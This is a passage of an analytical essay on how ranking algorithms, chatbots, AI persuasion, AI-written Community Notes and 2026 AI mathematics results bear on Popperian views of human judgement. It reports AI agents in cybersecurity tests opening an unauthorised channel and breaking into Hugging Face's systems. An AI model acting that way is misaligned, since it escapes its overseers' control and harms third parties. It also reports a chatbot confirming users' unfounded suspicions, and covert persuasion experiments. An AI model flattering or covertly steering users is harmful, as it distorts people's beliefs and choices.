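In 2023 Twitter, now X, published the weights it was using. A like counted for 0.5, a repost for 1 and a reply for 13.5. Suppose the program has two posts about the local council to show a woman who lives nearby:

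| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a public meeting | 10% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.128 |
| Insult aimed at the council | 4% | 2% | 3% | 0.445 |

She is less than half as likely to like the insult, but it scores more than three times as high because a reply counts 27 times as much as a like. The program would count her reply as a success even if it pointed out that the insult is false. The real formula had more terms, including a large penalty for posts that users were likely to report, but the program was still an optimiser, with no way to assess whether more replies were worth having.

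### Do feeds change what people think?

The computer scientist Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking in February 2023 and published the results in 2025. They asked about 800 users to judge posts from their own ranked feeds and posts they would have seen in a chronological feed. Among political posts, 46% in the ranked feed expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 38% in the chronological one. Users said these posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer the political posts that the ranking picked. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see, hostility fell, but people might have heard less from the other side.

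This shows what the program selected, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. University researchers worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to run the largest experiments on that question around the 2020 American election. They recruited more than 20,000 people on each platform and gave some of them a chronological feed for three months, while the others kept the ranked one. Those with the chronological feed spent less time on the platform, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change.

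*Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes two more of these experiments. In one, with about 23,000 Facebook users, researchers reduced posts from politically like-minded sources from roughly 54% of the feed to 36% for some of them. This had no detectable effect on polarisation, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, which is small. In the other, they removed reshared posts. Polarisation again stayed the same, but people learned less about the news.

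Experiments on X have found larger effects. In 2023 Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as crime and immigration. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) explains part of this difference. The ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after returning to the chronological feed.

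This also makes the 2020 results less reassuring. Those experiments mostly removed the ranking for people who had already used it for years. If a feed changes whom people follow, switching it off for three months can't show what it did to them earlier. Meta had also adjusted its standard feed around the election to reduce misinformation, so the baseline was a ranking with more safeguards than usual.

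In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed contempt for the other party or for democratic rules, and moved these posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points colder.

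On this evidence, feeds can shift opinions, but by a few points at most over several weeks. The experiments could miss a larger effect on the people who write the posts. If a newspaper starts writing angrier headlines because they rank better, readers with a chronological feed see those headlines too, so comparing the two groups of readers would not reveal the change.

### Handing judgement to an assistant

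A feed selects from what other people have written, while a chat assistant answers the user directly, so it can affect how she reasons as well as what she sees. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for signs that users were handing over their judgement. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

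They looked for three kinds of harm, which they illustrate with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince him that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort his beliefs. It might pressure him into ranking jobs above wildlife when he doesn't think that way, which would distort his value judgements. Or he might ask it to write his comment to the planners and send the result even though it doesn't express his view, which would distort his actions.

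One language model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of harm. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The ratings mostly measure the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or does next.

Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three severe ratings, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with this rating. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software.

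In these conversations, Claude often agreed too readily with what the user already believed. It seldom invented falsehoods. In some of the worst cases, people suspected that relatives or government agencies were spying on them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". In Popper's terms, these users had made a conjecture and asked for criticism, but Claude simply agreed. The gardener got more help with her thinking from her neighbour, who pointed out that the weather had turned warm.

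Some conversations also showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and often acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, they had sent messages or taken other steps that they regretted. One user wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition." These figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't always report it to the chatbot later.

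To look for a trend, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, especially from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people talk about can't fully explain the increase. But people who rate conversations aren't typical users, and the kind of people who do so may have changed. The study also covers only one company's chatbot, and the researchers analyzed each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a person over several months.

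Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with potential for harm, but their ratings were much lower when they later showed regret about something they had done. A company that trains its assistant on immediate approval could therefore reward it for agreeing too much. In a test of this with one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training, picking the highest-scoring answers did not make harmful ones much more or less common.

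*Who's in Charge?* connects these individual cases to gradual disempowerment through the competition described earlier between people with AI assistants and people working alone. It adds that the effects can build up, since someone who acts on a false belief may lose the friends who would have questioned it, and then have even more reason to ask the chatbot. But the researchers describe Kulveit and colleagues' scenario as more permanent and more pervasive than anything they measured, and say it could happen with or without this kind of individual harm. Their results show that a tool can weaken a person's judgement, but don't show that this is happening to whole societies.

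### Can AI out-argue people?

The users in that study mostly went looking for agreement. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI system tries to change someone's mind, and found that AI models moved opinions further than human persuaders did. British participants rated a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned more if they did well.

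After this defeat, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. The researchers also tested a restricted AI that had to write messages of about human length at about human speed. The table compares the retrained debaters and the restricted AI with the unrestricted AI, which moved opinions by about 14 points on average.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds to reply | Points behind unrestricted AI |
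|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Same debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters, so the advantage seems to come from how much the AI can write. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. In a typical 14-minute conversation, the unrestricted AI therefore made a claim about every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check.

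Participants also couldn't tell which claims were false. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and those who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up. This is a serious problem for a theory in which criticism removes bad ideas. Participants were free to object, and their partner would have answered, but the claims came faster than they could test them.

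Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, AI increased donations to Save the Children, compared with a neutral chat, by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

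Outside an experiment, few people would listen to a chatbot argue for 14 minutes when they had opened it for another task. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a more realistic risk in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

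Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of such persuasion working in the real world, even though any campaign or intelligence agency could try it.

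The method that worked in this experiment was the one in which people were told what was going on, which favors the Popperian reply. Open persuasion gives people "reasons they can inspect (and of course reject)", as Simon (2026) puts it in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, whereas manipulation deceives them.

Covert influence may be stronger when people use AI to work out what they think, because they adopt the words it supplies as their own. In an open debate, they would have to defend their view against someone else's. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports on a study in which 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty with help from a biased AI system. Their views moved in the direction of the system's bias, whether it leaned left or right. Warning them about the bias, beforehand or afterwards, made no difference.

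Even a 1-point effect could matter if one company's assistant pushed everybody the same way, because among 100 million users it would change about a million minds, at least for a while. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for, but also that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer rivals. In either case people would choose the goals, so this is closer to a concentration of power than to humanity as a whole losing power.

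### AI-written corrections on X

Covert persuasion is hard to criticise because people don't know it is happening. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), moderators and users objected only after the experiment had ended. X has tried a more open arrangement, in which AI systems write labelled corrections and people decide whether to publish them.

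The arrangement is part of Community Notes, through which volunteers add short notes with sources to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and a program publishes those that people who usually disagree with one another find helpful. It learns each rater's viewpoint from past ratings and fits roughly this equation:

Rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

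The program publishes a note if its helpfulness term is high enough. Suppose 90 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning people rate a note, and all 90 on the left but only two on the right find it helpful. The note has 92 approvals out of 100, but the equation attributes much of that support to slant. In a simplified version of the equation, the note scores 60%, the average of the two groups' approval rates (100% and 20%). A note that 80% of each group found helpful would score 80%, despite getting only 80 approvals.

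Since September 2025, outsiders have been able to run AI systems that propose notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the largest, called the Community Writer, which their own team at X's parent company runs. It works as follows:

1. A program predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note.
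2. Versions of the language model Grok research those posts and draft notes.
3. Other programs reject drafts that volunteers would probably dislike or that have weak sources.
4. Volunteers rate the notes that remain.
5. A further program watches the ratings and deletes notes that are doing badly.

In June 2026 this system wrote 52% of the notes that X published, while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings. Of the posts with a published note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people, so each covered many posts that the other missed. The daily number of published notes rose by 86% in about a year. The increase probably slows the spread of misleading posts, because in one study that Miller and colleagues cite, reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% after a note appeared.

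Outside researchers have tested AI-written notes too. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher. The advantage was smaller among people with stronger views, particularly on the right. Raters thought the AI notes had better sources and less biased language, but they were also more likely to call them unnecessary, often because the AI had corrected a joke.

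X published 13% of these AI notes and 18% of the human ones. The AI could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

### What keeps people's judgement in the loop?

The main safeguard is a rule that AI may propose notes but may not rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) argues that trust in the system should come from the volunteers' judgement, whoever writes the notes. People can also write notes on any post they choose, including posts the AI has skipped. This matters because the Community Writer's first step discards 83% of the posts in its largest feed. That feed contains 73% of the posts on which people write successful notes, but only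 56% are left after this step. If people stopped writing notes, the program would largely determine which posts get them.

Volunteers have implicit influence here because X can't publish a note without their ratings. Their time is limited, though, and 54% of notes still waiting for a decision have fewer than ten ratings, which is roughly the minimum for publication. The Community Writer reduces volunteers' work by deleting some notes after only three or four ratings, but this also gives the first few raters more influence.

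It already contains a model that predicts whether volunteers will find a note helpful. As this model improves, X will have more reason to skip the ratings and publish the notes it predicts people will approve. The notes might look much the same at first. But a model trained on old ratings can't account for an objection that nobody has made yet, and if people stopped rating, it would have no new objections to learn from. In this way, X could replace people's criticism with predictions of it, even if none of its software is a creative person.

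People could also stop using their own judgement while still rating notes. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of the human-written notes cited Grok as a source. If raters also ask Grok whether a note is right, their ratings of notes that Grok wrote will partly reflect Grok's own assessment. The persuasion experiments add to this worry, because people found false claims about as convincing as true ones. Raters do at least have a short text, a link to its source and time to read both.

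*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) considers what would keep claims open to challenge when AI systems do most of the work. The essay begins with an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests found an unauthorised way to communicate. They cooperated very well, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, sharing discoveries and dividing up tasks. About 700 of them then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the tests, a goal that nobody had approved.

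Törnberg mostly discusses science, where AI agents can now produce papers faster than anyone can check them. One proposal would require agents to review other work before publishing their own. Another is to treat every publication as provisional, reward agents for finding mistakes, and link each correction to later work that relied on the faulty result. The second proposal is close to Popper's view of knowledge, and it doesn't require the agents to be creative persons. Someone would still have to separate useful criticism from many pointless challenges.

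Reviewers should also come from different operators and, if possible, use different underlying models. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 20% chance of missing an error. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. If they are copies of one model that miss the same errors, all three will miss it 20% of the time, so the second and third won't catch anything the first missed. Community Notes has a mild version of this problem, because one system built on Grok writes more than half of the published notes. For now, human raters provide the independent check.

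These are still proposals. Törnberg runs an experimental journal for AI agents that follows several of them, and suggests testing the rest by giving similar groups of agents different rules. Experiments could show which rules catch the most errors, but people would still have to decide what the agents should work on. Törnberg thinks whoever decides should answer to the people affected. Community Notes only partly meets that standard. X publishes the code and data, so outsiders can check how the system works, but users can't vote out the company's owners if the owners decide to let software do the rating.

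## AI mathematics in 2026: are these systems still only tools?

The software in the cases so far averaged incomes, set prices, ranked posts and drafted short notes, and a follower of Deutsch can fairly easily call nearly all of it a tool. Mathematics is a harder test because settling a famous open problem usually takes a new idea, and according to the Popperian reply, only persons can have such ideas. In 2026 AI systems settled many of these problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Whether the systems are still only tools depends on what they contributed, so this section describes three of the results in some detail.

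### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because each point has four neighbours and each pair contains two points.

A finer grid gives more pairs that are one unit apart. On a grid of whole numbers, each point has 12 others at a distance of 5. Four lie along its row and column, and the other eight are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other. If you shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, all 12 are one unit away, which gives about 6n pairs. Scaling a distance of √1105 to one unit instead gives each point 32 partners, or about 16n pairs. Erdős showed that the number of partners keeps rising as the grid grows, but more slowly than any fixed power of n. He conjectured that no arrangement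 could do much better.

An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the model's proof. Erdős's grid consists of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Number theorists know of richer number systems in which each number corresponds to a list of f points in the plane instead of one. The model used systems with many special numbers whose f points all lie exactly one unit from the origin. Adding a special number to any other number moves all f of the other number's points by one unit. So if you keep only the first point from each list, you get a set of points in the plane with a great many pairs one unit apart.

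Suppose a system supplies 100^f points and 2^f special numbers. Each point then has about 2^f partners, which makes roughly 200^f pairs, or the number of points raised to the power 1.15. The power stays the same however large f becomes, whereas Erdős had conjectured that no fixed power above 1 was possible. The true figure is much closer to 1; according to OpenAI (2026), the mathematician Will Sawin has shown that it can be 1.014. At that power, doubling the guaranteed number of partners would take about 3 × 10^21 times as many points, so the result has no obvious practical use.

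Most of the ingredients were old. Number theorists already knew that suitable systems existed, and others had used them to design codes. The unusual step was to let f grow. Sawin explains that taking more and more points from one number system, the natural way to extend Erdős's grid, only reproduces Erdős's result and gives no hint that a different system would help. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had thought of letting f grow when he briefly looked for a counterexample himself, but he found the idea "very scary" because it often fails and is hard to think through.

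Most experts believed the conjecture, but the model spent most of its recorded reasoning trying to refute it. It quickly tried and dropped ideas from many areas of mathematics, then became methodical once it reached the one that worked. A Popperian should recognise this as something like conjecture and criticism.

The model did not choose the problem, which came from a collection of Erdős's questions that OpenAI was using to test it. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a later version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. That version is 14,831 lines long and assumes two earlier theorems without proving them.

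### The Unique Games Conjecture

In one kind of problem, you colour the points of a network, and each connection has a rule that fixes the colour of one end once you have chosen the other. With two colours and three points, the rules might be that A matches B, B matches C, and A differs from C. No colouring obeys all three rules, but it is easy to obey two.

If some colouring obeys every rule, a computer can find it quickly by choosing a colour for one point, following the rules from there, and trying another colour if that fails. In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that the problem becomes intractable once a few rules conflict. He proposed that, given enough colours, distinguishing a network where 99% of the rules can hold together from one where at most 1% can is as hard as a family of problems that researchers believe no efficient method can solve. According to *New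 series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018), if Khot was right, researchers would know the best possible algorithm for every problem of satisfying as many constraints as possible, such as seating wedding guests who have conflicting requests.

Researchers had got about halfway to a proof by 2018, and some had expected the conjecture to be false. OpenAI released a complete proof on 6 October 2026. The next day Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, published text messages about it from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". In this kind of proof, a code is a way of writing information with enough repetition that a checker can detect errors after reading only a few places. Moshkovitz said the new code was neither the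 "long code" nor the "short code" that specialists already had.

She also found the paper almost unreadable. It cited earlier work without explaining how it overcame known obstacles. She asked Astra, an OpenAI model, what one central component was meant to do, and Astra pieced together an answer from claims throughout the paper. She still suspects a more natural proof exists.

Khot's Unique Games conjecture was one of about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave the model. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all the results came from a single AI agent responding to a single prompt, and each took about three hours of computing on average. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* quotes the prompt as telling the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. A Lean check confirmed the Unique Games proof.

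### The invariant subspace problem

Some rules for transforming arrows stretch certain arrows without turning them. The line through such an arrow stays in place, and mathematicians call it an invariant subspace. Every linear transformation has one in a space with complex coordinates and a finite number of dimensions (two or more). According to The Conversation's *Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace problem'?*, mathematicians began asking in the mid-20th century whether the same was true in infinitely many dimensions.

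The best-known version of the invariant subspace problem concerns Hilbert space, which one can picture as all infinite lists of numbers whose squares have a finite sum. The question is whether every bounded linear transformation of this space has an invariant subspace other than the two trivial ones, zero and the whole space. The Swedish mathematician Per Enflo posted a 13-page paper in 2023 arguing that the answer was yes. In December 2026 Anthropic presented a proof by its model Claude that the answer is no, based on a transformation Claude had constructed that has no such subspace.

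Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines the construction. Claude started with finite spaces and transformations that eventually turn everything into zero. For example, a transformation might shift a list of three numbers one place to the right and drop the last, so that (a, b, c) becomes (0, a, b), then (0, 0, a), and finally (0, 0, 0). Claude combined such spaces into larger and larger ones, making small changes so that the transformations approached a limit on infinite lists. Each finite stage has invariant subspaces, but the limit has none. Building an infinite object in stages is a familiar technique, so the hard part was presumably finding changes small enough to reach a limit but large enough to leave no invariant subspace.

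As with the other two results, the question came from people, who had been working on it for decades.

### Does a checked proof count as an explanation?

Deutsch says that only persons create explanations, and a proof can be correct without explaining much. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, made this distinction in November 2026, after Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. WFTV's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* quotes him as saying that working through an ordinary paper should give someone a deep understanding of why the result is true. A computer had checked millions of lines of Lean code for the Riemann proof, but Kontorovich did not yet understand the proof.

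The same happened with part of the Yang-Mills problem, which concerns the equations behind three of the four fundamental forces. Five physicists confirmed that OpenAI's Lean code, about a million lines long, addressed the right question. But they wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the accompanying 1,147-page proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

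A defender of Deutsch could therefore say that these systems produce proofs and people still have to turn them into explanations. This fits some of the evidence. Nine mathematicians shortened and generalised the unit distance proof, and one of them, Thomas Bloom, gave "a moderated yes" to his own question of whether the proof had taught us anything new about the problem. But the shorter version explains the same idea as the model's original, which Arul Shankar, another of the nine, called quite well written. And when Moshkovitz wanted to understand the Unique Games proof, she too got some of the explanation from a model.

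### AI as a critic of published theory

Popper's method requires refutation as well as conjecture. Toda (2026), in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, tested whether AI models could refute published work by giving them four economics papers that each contained a mistake. He had helped find or correct all four mistakes, so he knew where they were. He first asked about the key result, then challenged the model's answer where necessary. The table shows how three models did.

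| Paper | Gemini | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tirole (1985) | Called the proof sound; gave in only after seeing the published correction | Called it correct, then admitted a gap; no valid counterexample | Called the result correct but the proof incomplete; found the main flaw after one pointed question, then built a counterexample |
| Kocherlakota (1992) | Called it sound; found a counterexample when challenged | Called it essentially correct; found a counterexample when challenged | Found the mistake at once and supplied a correct proof |
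| Miao and Wang (2018) | Wrong at first | Right at once | Right at once |
| Stachurski and Toda (2019) | Called it sound, then admitted a gap | Called it correct, then admitted a gap | Found the gaps at once |

The proof in Kocherlakota's paper wrongly assumed that a quantity which never settles down must keep making jumps of at least some fixed size. ChatGPT offered the counterexample sin(log(t + 1)), which moves up and down between −1 and 1 forever, but in smaller and smaller steps as t increases. It also supplied a replacement proof, which Toda thought was more elegant than the correction he had published himself.

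That correction may have been in the models' training data, however. The paper by Jean Tirole, a Nobel laureate, is a cleaner test because its correction came out in *Econometrica* only in May 2026, although a draft had been online since July 2025. Tirole had argued that when one quantity in his model shrinks to zero, the interest rate must settle at its long-run level. He had overlooked that the interest rate could rise without limit while the economy's capital fell toward zero. With web search and memory switched off, ChatGPT endorsed Tirole's result until Toda questioned this step. It then built a counterexample that differed from the published one. Refine, a paid service that checks papers, also missed the problem in its initial report, but confirmed it and produced a counterexample when Toda pressed the point in a chat.

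Toda concluded that AI could not yet refute economic theory on its own, but that a competent person using a strong model would probably do better than a typical referee. His results are slightly more favorable to ChatGPT than that conclusion, since it found the mistakes in two of the papers as soon as he named the proposition to check. He also doubts that many referees read proofs. Tirole's error had remained for more than 40 years in a paper with over 2,000 citations.

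This was in June, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since. A model had already refuted a conjecture in May that nearly every expert believed, without anyone pointing to a weakness. Models may be more critical when told to resolve an open question than when asked whether a respected author's proof is correct. The answers to Toda resemble the chatbot conversations in which Claude agreed too readily with what people already thought. Someone who wants criticism from such a system may have to ask for it, and they must first suspect a problem.

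### How original are the ideas?

Mathematicians immediately disagreed about the unit distance proof. Shankar wrote in May that it showed AI models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood thought that a group with the expertise of the nine people who wrote about the proof would have found a counterexample if it had spent as long looking for one as the nine spent studying the model's. But she added that nobody would have had a reason to assemble such a group. According to a June Ars Technica article, reposted by SoylentNews, the model combined existing ideas cleverly but did not pioneer any new technique.

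The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints amount to k yes-or-no choices, someone without them could try all 2^k combinations, so the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, where t is the time needed to finish the proof with the right hints. Ten choices give about a thousand combinations, and 40 give about a trillion. Gowers guessed that the unit distance proof needed few hints, such as to look for a counterexample and to let the number systems grow. But a surprising hint should count for more than its length, and he admitted that he had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture.

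Gowers said in May he was relieved that the model had found a counterexample, because a proof would probably have required a major new idea. He also bet that AI would soon solve many problems that mathematicians could not explain away as easier than expected. He seems to have won that bet within five months. The Unique Games result is a proof that rests on a code specialists had not seen before, and Moshkovitz had spent much of her career on the problem. Ars Technica's judgement in June was reasonable at the time, but it doesn't apply to the systems available by October.

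Brute force is also a poor explanation. In July Anthropic's model Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim in algebra, by finding a counterexample. According to the blogger Alberto, Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, thought it "highly unlikely" that the model had found it by brute force.

Richard Meadows has complained about the word "creativity", and these results show how it can cause confusion. In ordinary English, someone who invents a strange new code to settle a famous conjecture is creative. In Deutsch's sense, creativity is the ability to create any explanation at all, which no list of mathematical successes can establish. The Popperian reply has to use Deutsch's sense to decide who is a person, but its claim that society can't do without people relies on the ordinary sense, because society needs the new code.

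### Solving problems and choosing them

Deutsch has a different test, which is whether a system chooses its own problems. He applied it when he accepted Sam Altman's example of a model that solves quantum gravity and can explain why it picked that problem. According to The Decoder, he added that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story". Deutsch said this before any of the results described here, but they don't overturn it. The story of the unit distance proof is that Erdős asked a question, OpenAI put it on a list, and the model worked on it because it was told to.

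AI has not solved quantum gravity either. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (from about the start of December 2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process, trying to produce a realistic theory, and failed. Success would have met only part of Deutsch's condition, because the researcher had picked the problem.

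People who build and follow these systems have described the same limit. OpenAI wrote in May, "People choose the problems that matter." OpenAI's Noam Brown said in August that Astra was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures. In October the economist Joshua Gans wrote that nobody could yet show AI to be better than people at making conjectures, though he expected that to change soon. Gowers had predicted in May that AI would soon be good at asking interesting questions and building theories.

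In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) wrote in September that he recoils from the "neverending shell game" of sceptics who announce a new requirement each time AI meets the old one. The accusation would be unfair to Deutsch on this point, because in 2019 he was already contrasting chess engines with minds that could refuse to play. But he also told Dwarkesh Patel that only an artificial person could have an idea as new as the smartphone, and that kind of claim now looks much weaker.

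Solving a problem and choosing one also overlap, because a mathematician working on a hard problem has to choose smaller ones along the way. The recorded reasoning behind the unit distance proof includes the remark "Number fields deserve a closer look", which is a decision about what to investigate. The inventor of the new code must also have decided to look for a code. Many doctoral students work on a problem that their supervisor gave them, and nobody doubts that they are persons. Unlike these AI systems, however, a student can come back a month later and say that the problem is dull and another one is better.

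It is hard to tell whether the models could do this, because they were prompted to solve the problems they were given and had no chance to try. A fairer test would let a model spend months on questions of its own and then see whether mathematicians took them up. Deutsch could still object that "find something interesting" is itself an assignment, but that objection would seem fairly weak if the system kept finding problems that people had missed.

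### What follows on each reading

If these systems are persons, the Popperian reply is that they will join an open society as fellow critics. But they have no rights and no say in what they work on, and two companies own them. By Deutsch's standards this is forced labour. Freeing them would not solve the problem of pace. OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts, and Aaronson wrote the next day that people had understood almost none of the proofs. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company included a procedure for revising the papers, and it has since withdrawn three. This allows some error correction, but human mathematicians can take part only as fast as they can read the papers.

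If the systems are instead not persons, they have done work that, according to the reply, only persons could do. The reply's third premise, that tools cannot supply new explanations, is then false or at least much too broad. A defender could answer that mathematics is a special case because a computer can check the result, so passing Lean's check is like reaching checkmate, and the model is an optimiser with a well-defined goal. This answer is somewhat persuasive, since most questions in politics or business have no such checker, and even physicists have to wait for experiments. But a defender who gives it concedes that an optimiser can come up with something completely new when its goal is clear, and plenty of paid work has goals that are clear enough.

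Steven Pinker raised the possibility of a system that is both creative and obedient, which Deutsch rejected. The best candidate so far is the model that proved the Unique Games Conjecture, because it invented what it needed and stayed on the task. Deutsch argued that a machine forbidden to think certain thoughts would miss discoveries, but OpenAI didn't have to forbid any line of mathematics to keep the model working on the problem it was given.

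One could still argue that people are needed to choose the problems. That may well be true today, but it protects very few people. Erdős alone posed thousands of questions, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* traced AI's greatest mathematical successes up to August to his problems. A handful of people with his gift could supply such systems with problems for a long time. Defector adds that mathematicians have usually found new conjectures while struggling with old ones, so people who stop solving problems may also get worse at posing them. Alberto imagines a doctoral student who has spent 18 months on a problem that Astra has just solved. The student can move up to more abstract work, as others advise, but there are fewer places at that level than at the one below.
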